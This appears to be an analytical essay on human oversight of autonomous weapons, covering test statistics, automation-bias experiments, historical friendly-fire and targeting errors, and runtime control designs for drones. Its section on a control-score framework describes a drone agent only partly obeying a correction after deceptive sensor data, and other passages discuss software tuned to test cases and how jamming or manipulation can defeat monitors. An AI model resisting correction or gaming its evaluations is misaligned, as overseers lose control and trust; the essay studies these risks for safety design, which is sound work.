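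The trials must also be independent. If 299 flights all pass over the same ten farms, each with one tractor, the evidence may be worth little more than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

An enemy is a harder problem because he chooses cases deliberately. Once he finds a decoy that fools the software, he can keep using it. Gallego warned in his letter to the defense secretary that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops, so that allies withdraw basing or overflight rights. The directive calls for tests against enemies who adapt, but testers can only try the tricks they can think of.

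Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that developers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but software updates may soon make the weapon in the field differ from the one that passed testing. Under the directive, testers must check that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features, and some changes may require a new operational test of the whole system. A unit that updates its software every week can't fly thousands of trials each time. It would have to rely on a library of recorded cases, and developers may end up tuning the software to those cases.

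Software that hasn't changed can still make errors when its data is wrong. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility, according to NOTUS.

The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially" from what the officials approved. This list is good, but the directive doesn't define "substantially", and approvals have no expiry date.

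The drone unit could be more specific and reopen its file after any retraining of the software, any new camera, vehicle model, terrain or season, and any decoy that has worked once. A single mistake of a new kind should also be enough to reopen it. Waiting for the error count to rise would be much worse. With a true error rate of 1%, a hundred attacks include two or more wrong ones about a quarter of the time. Two wrong attacks would therefore be weak evidence that the rate had risen, and the unit would have to make several more wrong attacks before the evidence was convincing.

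### Certifying the weapon instead of approving each attack

A good gate takes a lot of work, but Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks it is a mistake to rely instead on the operator who approves each attack. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control.

Cummings draws her evidence from how people have performed when they were in control. In 1994, two American F-15s over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that their pilots had mistaken for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the colleague who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Cummings argues that people can't exercise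 meaningful control when they are under time pressure and have too much information, some of it wrong.

She would have a senior decision-maker certify, at the strategic layer, that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. At the design layer, engineers and the military would certify that the weapon is more likely than a human to identify and engage that target successfully. In her view, a Tomahawk cruise missile fired at a mapped building already meets this standard and is more accurate than a pilot would be.

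Cummings would not use autonomous weapons for now against targets that move or appear without warning, because vision software in 2019 failed on things as simple as a school bus lying on its side. A weapon would first have to prove significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying targets and at responding to events within the rules of engagement. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that met this standard, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to certify one. By her standard, the drone unit would still need human approval for each attack, because it hunts vehicles that move and hide.

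Cummings is right that a person's presence proves little. But her other example, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, fits her argument poorly. US intelligence had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, and three journalists died. Certifying the bomb would not have prevented their deaths, because the mistake was in the choice of target, where she wants to rely most on human judgment.

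"Better than humans" is also an ambiguous standard. The drone unit's software might beat an operator who works alone and still do worse than the operator and software together, which is the arrangement that greater autonomy would replace. Average error rates also don't show how many drones will make the same mistake at once. Two pilots will often make different mistakes, whereas a thousand drones with the same program will make the same one. And because certification happens before an attack, it can't rule out that a civilian car will pull up beside the tank.

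Her verdict on vision software is seven years old, and the software has improved a great deal since. That is a reason to run the comparison again, with trained crews and real decoys, but it doesn't weaken her demand that the weapon be proven first. For a mapped building or an incoming missile, certification can reasonably be the main safeguard. For the drone unit, it should probably supplement human approval, at least until someone repeats the comparison.

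### Whether the gates only open

All of this assumes that officials are free to refuse to give a weapon more autonomy. Critics fear that they aren't, and that autonomy is far easier to increase than to reduce.

Part of the worry is that officials with a deadline to meet will find it hard to accept that their software needs another 3,000 trials. The November 2026 memo on the new autonomous warfare command, which Vincent obtained, sets dates for guidance to the forces, for robotics career fields and for choosing a commander. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

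Incentives may matter more. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November that tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The memo keeps legal reviews and doesn't govern the senior review, from which many of these defences would be exempt anyway. But its reporting rule is one-sided. If officials must record the risk of refusing a request and nobody records the risk of approving it, approval becomes the safer choice for their careers.

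The offices that would supply the evidence are also short of staff or may lose funding. The Pentagon's operational test office sets the standards for realistic testing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, though Congress may refuse. The responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to a government audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. In both senior reviews, officials are to verify that a weapon is consistent with this plan.

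Some of the evidence that safeguards won't hold is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's clash with the AI company Anthropic as a clear sign that they won't. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February the department rejected those limits. This shows that the Pentagon won't let a supplier set its rules, but it doesn't show whether the Pentagon will follow its own.

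The Pentagon will not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders have no public count of approvals and refusals. There is at least one clear case of a move to less autonomy, when the Royal Air Force requested a Brimstone missile that let people pick the target.

Still, the longer a force has operated with more autonomy, the harder it is to return to less. The US Army corps that did its targeting with Maven and a small staff couldn't just order a return to its old method, because the people it would need have other jobs or never joined. The drone unit would face the same problem on a small scale once its spare operators had left.

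There is also a serious case for speed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Troops can die while a working defence awaits approval. So can civilians, if the US government was right in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can lower the risk of collateral damage. And after developers have fixed the software's trouble with tractors, drones keep flying with the old version until the review ends.

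Commanders also have their own reasons to want weapons that work. Michael Horowitz, whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. That trust is reasonable for failures that hurt the user, such as a drone attacking its own side. It is less reassuring when a drone sets fire to a farmer's tractor ten kilometres behind the front, because the unit may never find out.

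The drone unit could get much of the speed without a process that only ever increases autonomy. It could fast-track corrections that narrow what the software attacks, and keep the full review for anything that adds targets, areas or time. It could record the risk of acting and the risk of waiting in the same file, under the same signature. Its approvals and waivers could expire after perhaps six months, which is about how long Senator Mike Rounds expects any AI policy to stay current. Without renewal, the unit would return to the previous level of autonomy, and a commander who wanted to keep the higher level would have to bring new evidence. Because an approval could expire during a battle, the rule would need to let a named officer sign for a short extension.

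## What a human supervisor can contribute at each step

The value of a human check depends largely on how many of the software's mistakes it catches. If the software proposes *N* attacks, a share *e* of them wrong, and operators stop a share *c* of the wrong ones, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong attacks go ahead. The table applies this formula, with invented catch rates, to the drone unit's 400 proposals a month, 8 of which are wrong.

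| | Approve each attack | Supervise with a veto | Authorise an area and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person does about each target | Checks live video, then approves or refuses | Has 30 seconds to object | Nothing |
| Catch rate (invented) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Hurried review would triple the number of wrong attacks, even with the same software. To bring the number back down to two, developers would have to cut the software's error rate from 2% to about 0.67%, and testers would need roughly 450 error-free trials to show the lower rate with 95% confidence.

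A commander who authorises an area can still prevent mistakes by choosing it carefully. If the drones meet half as many civilian vehicles there, perhaps four of the eight wrong attacks never happen. An operator who catches half of the wrong proposals would prevent the same number. But the choice of area protects civilians less if more of them drive in after the commander has authorised it.

The unit can't learn from a month of combat what share of wrong proposals its operators catch. If they caught six of eight, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%, and the unit may never hear about mistakes that nobody noticed. To measure the rate, it would have to include staged wrong proposals in exercises. With a hundred of them, it could estimate a 75% catch rate to within about nine percentage points.

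### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's good advice in favour of one's own worse judgment. In the drone unit, automation bias would let wrong attacks through and algorithm aversion would let tanks escape.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

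Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports higher figures from a simulation of drone warfare, run with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and chose whether to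 fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Giving it a human shape and gestures made little difference.

The two studies' results are closer than they look. Horowitz and Kahn's 23% switching rate covers every round with advice, including the roughly half in which the adviser agreed and gave people no reason to switch. When the adviser disagreed, people probably switched in nearly half of the rounds.

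Holbrook's participants also had little to rely on except a fading memory, and nobody told them that the robot was guessing. Deferring to a partner who seems competent is not foolish in that position. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice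 was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

The researchers suggest that military training and familiarity with AI explain the gap. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they can't show that training caused the gap.

Their figure for algorithm aversion is harder to believe. They classed about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice. The cadets had 516 trials, and the advice was correct in about half of them, so 229 rejections would mean that the cadets turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and didn't need to change.

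The experiment also doesn't establish that trained operators catch more than 90% of wrong proposals. The cadets identified each aircraft before they saw any advice, whereas the drone unit's operators see the software's label first. Bad advice was also common in the experiment, while only one in 50 of the drone unit's proposals is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people are more likely to accept bad advice when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so better software may lower the catch rate.

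The participants closest to real targeting staff were the 2,015 Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), who used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

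This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to AI. But the reported result concerns willingness to approve a strike, and a person can distrust software in general and still approve the bad targets it proposes. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also wondered whether the personnel would have behaved the same way if nobody had been studying them.

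Advice can also shift moral judgments, which can't be checked against a right answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a fictional war. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. No cadets answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Still, an officer's view of what is proportionate may depend partly on what the system recommends.

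The closest figure for an actual catch rate comes from medicine. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong AI recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. At those rates, the drone unit would carry out four wrong attacks a month and turn down about 65 of its 392 lawful targets. Night shifts might do worse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a test of undersea threat detection in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

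### Measuring the person's share of the outcome

Another approach is to measure how much of what the weapon does depends on the operator at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, do this with entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible results have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

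and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0.

Let *Z* be the outcome (attack or no attack) and *Y* the software's classification of the vehicle. The person's share of responsibility is then

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the software's classification is known. The operators' share is 0 if they always do what the software recommends, because nothing then remains uncertain, and 1 if the classification doesn't help predict what they will do.

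Suppose the drone unit's software examines 800 vehicles, proposes attacks on 400 and passes over the other 400. Operators reject six proposals, all of them wrong, and never attack a vehicle that the software passed over.

1. The drones attack 394 of the 800 vehicles, which is almost exactly half, so *H*(*Z*) is about 1 bit.
2. Operators refuse 6 of the 400 proposals, or 1.5%. The entropy of a split between 1.5% and 98.5% is 0.112 bits.
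3. The drones never attack the vehicles that the software passed over, so the entropy there is 0.
4. Each group contains half of the vehicles, so *H*(*Z*|*Y*) = 0.5 × 0.112 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.056 bits.
5. The operators' share is 0.056 / 1, or about 6%.

These operators prevent three-quarters of the wrong attacks, but their share of the outcome is 6%. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and they call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop "misleading".

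The ratio measures influence, which can be useless. If the operators had picked the six proposals at random, their share would still be 6%, but they would almost certainly have stopped none of the wrong attacks. An operator who carefully checks every proposal and finds that the software is always right scores 0, as does one who approves everything without looking.

The model also leaves out time pressure. It treats approval and veto alike, because the person makes the final decision in both, and it assumes that error rates stay constant and that operators know how reliable the software is. A score near zero is a good reason to find out what the operators are doing, but it doesn't show whether they are useful, let alone who is legally to blame.

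### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings.

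Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives more detail, drawing on John Hawley's study of the Patriot. The operator had less than ten seconds between the detection of the Tornado and the missile's impact. After that accident, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire without a deliberate human step. Then an officer ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the order automatically triggered the attack that killed the F/A-18's pilot. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

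The Army had added a human decision to prevent another accident, but that decision triggered the missile launch. The extra step could have helped only if the officer had understood what his order would do.

People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

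### Lavender and the school at Minab

Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as possible targets, reportedly identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign, and many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. *Black Box Warfare* repeats these reports in a passage that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security. At 20 seconds per target, checking the whole list would have taken about 206 hours of work.

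Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* article, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

If they are right, the rule was more of a problem than the operators who followed it. An operator who approves a doubtful target because the orders treat its score as sufficient isn't showing automation bias, and more time to examine the target would not help much. The Israeli experiments may have found so little deference because their participants had no superior demanding more targets.

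Much less is known about AI's role in the mistaken US strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran. On 11 March 2026, a group of senators wrote to the defense secretary asking for answers. According to press reports, the data on the school was outdated, and US Central Command was using Maven extensively to speed up its targeting.

The claim that AI caused the strike is an allegation. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that AI-assisted targeting may be leading to fatal mistakes in Iran, and says it is unclear whether analysts can really assess the software's recommendations. Neither point shows that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that an officer approved it because the software recommended it.

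If outdated data was the cause, analysts working without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database. To catch the error, a reviewer would have needed evidence from another source, such as recent images of the building. With only the old military label, she could have approved the strike even after an hour of review.

### A minimum delay of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay for operational reasons if they notified Congress. The rule would not cover defences that must react at once, such as those that intercept rockets aimed at a tank.

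Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the five-second figure as falling between two limits. The lower limit comes from studies of drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. With less than about three seconds, they can't form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off. The upper limit comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse.

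Neither kind of study tested people reviewing targets. A driver has to notice the lorry ahead, while a targeting officer may have to work out whether a radio signal comes from the vehicle on her screen. The combat research is about old data and has little to do with thinking time, so it doesn't show that ten seconds of review would be too long.

The Patriot case is also awkward for the proposal. The operator may have had nearly twice the proposed minimum before the missile hit the Tornado, and it wasn't enough. The group concedes that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented the accident, but argues that judgment requires the delay as well as training and good displays. The delay might not have applied anyway, because the group would exempt interceptions of incoming munitions and the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile.

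People don't necessarily use the time they have, either. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but they still usually deferred to a robot whose answers were guesses.

The drone unit's 30-second veto already exceeds the five-second minimum. The proposed law would mainly affect the unit by requiring a waiver when it authorises an area. This requirement is probably the best argument for the law, since it makes commanders justify removing people from the decision. The group overstates the effect of the delay when it says semi-autonomous operation would become the default, because a weapon with a five-second veto is still autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

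### Whether nominal review is worse than none

The opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that rubber-stamp review slows an attack without making it safer. Reviewers add little unless they redo the software's work, and then there was little point in using the software. The article compares such reviewers to the "digital escorts" that Microsoft hired to satisfy Pentagon restrictions on foreign access. These were Americans who entered changes to government cloud systems for the engineers in China who maintained them, often without understanding the changes. The article recommends that armies either slow or narrow the software's task until people can properly review it, or admit that the decision is autonomous and design the controls for that.

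This argument is persuasive where reviewers see only the software's conclusion. It is less persuasive for the drone unit, whose operators can see, without repeating the software's analysis, that an "armoured vehicle" is pulling a plough. The article accepts that such sanity checks catch obvious errors.

Even at the hypothetical 25% catch rate, hurried review stops two wrong attacks a month. Whether that justifies the delay depends on how much harm the delay causes. If one lawful target in 20 escaped during the 30-second wait, about 20 enemy tanks would get away each month, and some of them would go on to kill people on the unit's own side.

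Nominal review does the most damage when other people rely on it. An official who believes that operators catch 75% of mistakes might approve software with a 2% error rate, expecting two wrong attacks a month. If operators catch only 25%, there will be six.

Shereshevsky gives a reason to think delay can have some benefit. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike every lawful target. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if every attack were lawful, the destruction could be far greater than before. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, without data, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software.

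The drone unit could address both problems by capping the number of proposals each operator receives in a shift. Operators would still have enough time for each video, and faster software would not by itself lead to more attacks.

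## How autonomy is cut back during a mission

At dawn, with clear farmland below and a good radio link, the drone unit's commander might allow attacks subject to a veto. By noon there may be fog, jamming and families leaving by the main road. Although collecting the evidence for more autonomy takes weeks or months, that autonomy has to be withdrawn within seconds once conditions leave the operating envelope, often before anyone at headquarters has noticed the change.

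### What a monitor can check

The usual arrangement, which aerospace engineers call runtime assurance, places a separate program between the autonomous controller and the vehicle to check each command against constraints such as speed limits, fuel limits and no-go areas. This filter lets safe commands through and modifies unsafe ones, as *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes. Some designs instead switch to a simpler backup controller.

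Designers must decide in advance what a weapon's monitor measures, which reading triggers a restriction, what the weapon may still do, and who can lift the restriction. The drone unit's monitor could measure the time since the operator's last signal. After two seconds without a signal, the drone would not be allowed to start an attack, but it could keep flying, filming and tracking. The operator would restore permission to attack after viewing fresh video.

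Time limits and boundaries suit this kind of monitor because engineers can write them as inequalities and test them thoroughly. A condition such as "no civilians nearby" is less suitable because the monitor would need recognition software to check it, and that software would make its own mistakes.

### A control score with five response levels

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring human control over military AI agents throughout a mission. These agents are programs that turn a general instruction into a plan and carry it out with software tools. The framework has six measures, each running from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

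| Measure | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of orders | 1 minus the average gap between what operators meant by their instructions and how the agent interpreted them | 0.7 |
| Effect of corrections | Actual change in behaviour divided by the change the operator wanted, relative to a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Agreement on the facts | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, relative to a set maximum | 0.6 |
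| Irreversibility budget left | 1 minus the share of the budget already used | 0.3 |
| Freshness of the last check-in | 1 minus the time since the last check-in, relative to a set maximum | 0.5 |
| Group coherence | Share of agents that respond correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

The irreversibility budget limits how much irreversible action an agent may take. Each action has a score from 0 (reading a database) to 1 (sending an authorisation to release a weapon), and the commander sets the maximum total score for the mission.

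The control score at time *t* is the lowest of the six measures:

*C*(*t*) = min(*n*₁(*t*), *n*₂(*t*), *n*₃(*t*), *n*₄(*t*), *n*₅(*t*), *n*₆(*t*))

The score determines the response level.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Check-ins become more frequent and the commander watches the measures actively |
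| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Agents may take only reversible actions, cannot spend more of the budget, and must check in before starting anything new |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Agents hold position and protect themselves; attacks stop, and every action needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents carry out a predefined behaviour, such as returning to base, and do nothing on their own initiative |

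Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions. Below 0.4, it takes away the agent's access to its tools, so compliance doesn't depend on the agent's own planning.

### The surveillance scenario

Sahoo illustrates the score with a hypothetical example in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. The numbers are invented, and the drones' tasks are unarmed.

1. At the start, the lowest measure is 0.92, so the score is 0.92 and the level is normal.
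2. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones' software rates the target as likely, though the operator has not endorsed it. Agreement on the facts falls to 0.64, and so does the score. The level becomes elevated, and the commander orders more frequent check-ins.
3. At 28 minutes, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. One of them complies only partly, moving 40% of its sensor time away. The measure for corrections falls to 0.67 and agreement on the facts to 0.58. The score is therefore 0.58, and the drones may take only reversible actions.
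4. At 33 minutes, the commander resets that drone's disputed assessments, and its software rebuilds them from sources that operators have checked. The score rises to 0.71, which is elevated again.
5. At 45 minutes, a scheduled check-in succeeds. The score reaches 0.86 and the level returns to normal.

Any fall below 0.6 also triggers a compulsory review after the mission.

Using the minimum of the six measures restricted the drones more than an average would have. The average would have been 0.87 at 23 minutes and 0.78 at 28, so the drones would have stayed at normal after the deception and never reached the restricted level. But the minimum depends only on the weakest measure. Sahoo writes that the score at 28 minutes reflected the compound effect of two failing measures, yet it would have been 0.58 even if the correction had worked perfectly.

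Some of the numbers also don't follow from the formulas. At the start, a correction ratio of 0.92 gives a measure of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. At 28 minutes, a ratio of 0.4 gives 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. If the target had stayed at 1, the score at 28 minutes would have been 0.40, at the bottom of the restricted level.

The recovery is a bigger problem. At 33 minutes the drones had 0.71 of the irreversibility budget left, and spent budget does not come back by itself, so the score could not have risen to 0.86 unless the commander refilled the budget. The framework lets her do this, but the scenario doesn't mention it. If the original budget was 5, a drone that had used 1.45 would need a new total of about 10.4 to reach 0.86. Part of the return to normal would then come from a larger budget rather than better control.

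### The same score on an armed drone

Suppose the drone unit adopted the framework, gave each drone a budget of 5 and counted each strike as 1. The score would be at most 0.8 after one strike, 0.6 after two and 0.4 after three. At 0.4 the drone may take only reversible actions, so a budget of 5 allows only three strikes. The low-budget alert is set at 0.3, so it would come too late to warn the crew. These faults are easy to fix, but they suggest that nobody has yet tested the rules on a weapon.

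More fundamentally, the score measures whether people are in control, but not whether they are right. If the software labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle and a hurried operator accepts the label, the score stays high because the two assessments match. If the operator correctly doubts the label, the score falls. The score therefore can't replace exercises that test operators with deliberately wrong proposals.

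Sahoo accepts that the measures need calibration and that an enemy could push the score down to make the agents stop working. One suggested defence is to hide the thresholds and vary them at random within approved ranges. That makes the drones harder to manipulate, but their own crew also finds it harder to predict when they will stop.

### Permissions that lapse and limits in hardware

*ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance; Eide and Holt, 2026) takes a different approach, designed for service and care robots. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, so permission to deliver meals in one care home does not extend to another. If the robot stops meeting the conditions for its permission, the system automatically suspends the permission and lowers the robot's autonomy by one level. A near miss or minor injury also automatically suspends the permission, and a serious injury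 ends it.

Automatic demotion is useful because no officer has to admit that an earlier approval was a mistake. But it would be strict for weapons. If every wrong proposal that an operator catches counts as a near miss, the drone unit, which catches six a month, would have six suspensions a month. Crews might respond by reporting fewer of the wrong proposals they catch.

Except when there is an incident, ARC works too slowly for a mission that changes by the minute. One illustrative condition for a higher level is that a robot needs at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, over at least 400 hours of supervised work. If the same limit applied afterwards, a robot would keep its level with one intervention in 400 hours and lose it with two. Eide and Holt present these figures as proposals that still need testing, and they give no rule for restoring a suspended permission.

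The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) enforces limits that people set before launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for defence in which an officer approves a mission plan, and some paragraphs of the plan have matching machine-readable rules. A dedicated chip in the vehicle tests each manoeuvre against these rules and blocks any that they don't allow, whether or not the radio works.

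Blycha and colleagues use the example of a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four rules run on the drone's chip, and two more run on a remote server that checks the records when the drone reconnects. An order to end the mission takes effect once it reaches the drone. Until then, the drone has authority to act only within the limits in the plan. They also list risks and practices for armed systems, but leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons to a second paper.

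This design would help the drone unit most when the unit authorises an area. A chip can count four attacks and 30 minutes even if the targeting software fails, but it can't tell whether a vehicle is a tractor, so a rule that allows attacks only on armoured vehicles would rely on the recognition software's label. A boundary would rely on a position that an enemy may have falsified. A recall sent one minute into a 30-minute authorisation might not arrive for 29 minutes. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that anything the drafters leave out of the rules stays unconstrained.

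One of the three designs reacts to the current state of control, one to the robot's record, and one to limits fixed beforehand. A weapon could use all three. The hardware limits seem the most useful to build first because they are the simplest to test and need neither a radio link nor an estimate of anyone's confidence.

### Restoring a lost permission

In Sahoo's scenario, going from restricted back to elevated takes five minutes, and the threshold is 0.6 in both directions. If the score hovered around 0.6, the drones could gain and lose permissions every few seconds.

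Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, calls this "permission flapping" in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He thinks weapons should lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. Depending on the mission, regaining a permission could require sustained good readings, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or a combination. One clean image should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted ones. The regained permission should also be tied to the evidence that justified it, so it ends if the software switches to another target or loads a new version.

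Engineers use the same idea, known as hysteresis, in thermostats. The drone unit could restrict its drones when the score falls below 0.6 but lift the restriction only after the score has stayed above 0.7 for five minutes. In the river scenario, the score of 0.71 at 33 minutes would have started a five-minute wait under this rule.

Restoring permissions slowly also protects against intermittent jamming, which, according to Oktenli, can cost less than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. If one good reading restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli wants testers to jam a weapon and plot its permissions over time to see whether any return too early.

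The designs differ on whether a person must approve restoring autonomy after it has been reduced. In Sahoo's framework, the level of autonomy follows the score, although the score may rise because of the commander's own actions. AULA is stricter, because a learning component may narrow what a system can do or refer a decision to a person, but only an authorised change to the rules can widen what the system can do. The stricter rule seems better for permission to attack, because restoring it by mistake can kill someone, while a delay usually means a missed opportunity. Navigation and filming can resume automatically. Under the stricter rule, however, a drone that is constantly jammed may never reach the person who has to approve.

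### When the radio link fails

If a drone stops attacking whenever it loses the link to its operator, it can't strike a bus while nobody is able to call it off. But the enemy will then put a jammer on every column, knowing that this protects its tanks. If the drone keeps attacking without the link, jamming helps the enemy much less, but no operator can intervene to protect civilians.

Suppose jamming cuts the link in 100 of the drone unit's 400 proposed attacks, and the software is still wrong 2% of the time. Stopping all 100 prevents two wrong attacks and 98 lawful ones, or 49 lawful attacks for each wrong one. If jamming also degrades the software's data and the error rate rises to 10%, stopping them prevents ten wrong attacks and 90 lawful ones, or nine to one. The unit may be able to attack some of the lawful targets later by other means, but it cannot undo a wrong attack. These ratios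 don't make a known wrong attack lawful, but they show why a commander would want to know the error rate under jamming as well as in normal conditions.

Oktenli would remove only the permissions that depended on the lost evidence, in response to the complaint that stopping a drone rewards jamming. A drone no longer allowed to attack can still navigate, follow a vehicle, relay data or return. Some types of target might remain eligible for attack if several independent onboard sensors agree. This makes jamming less rewarding, but a tank protected by a jammer is still safe unless it is one of those types or another weapon can use the drone's tracking data.

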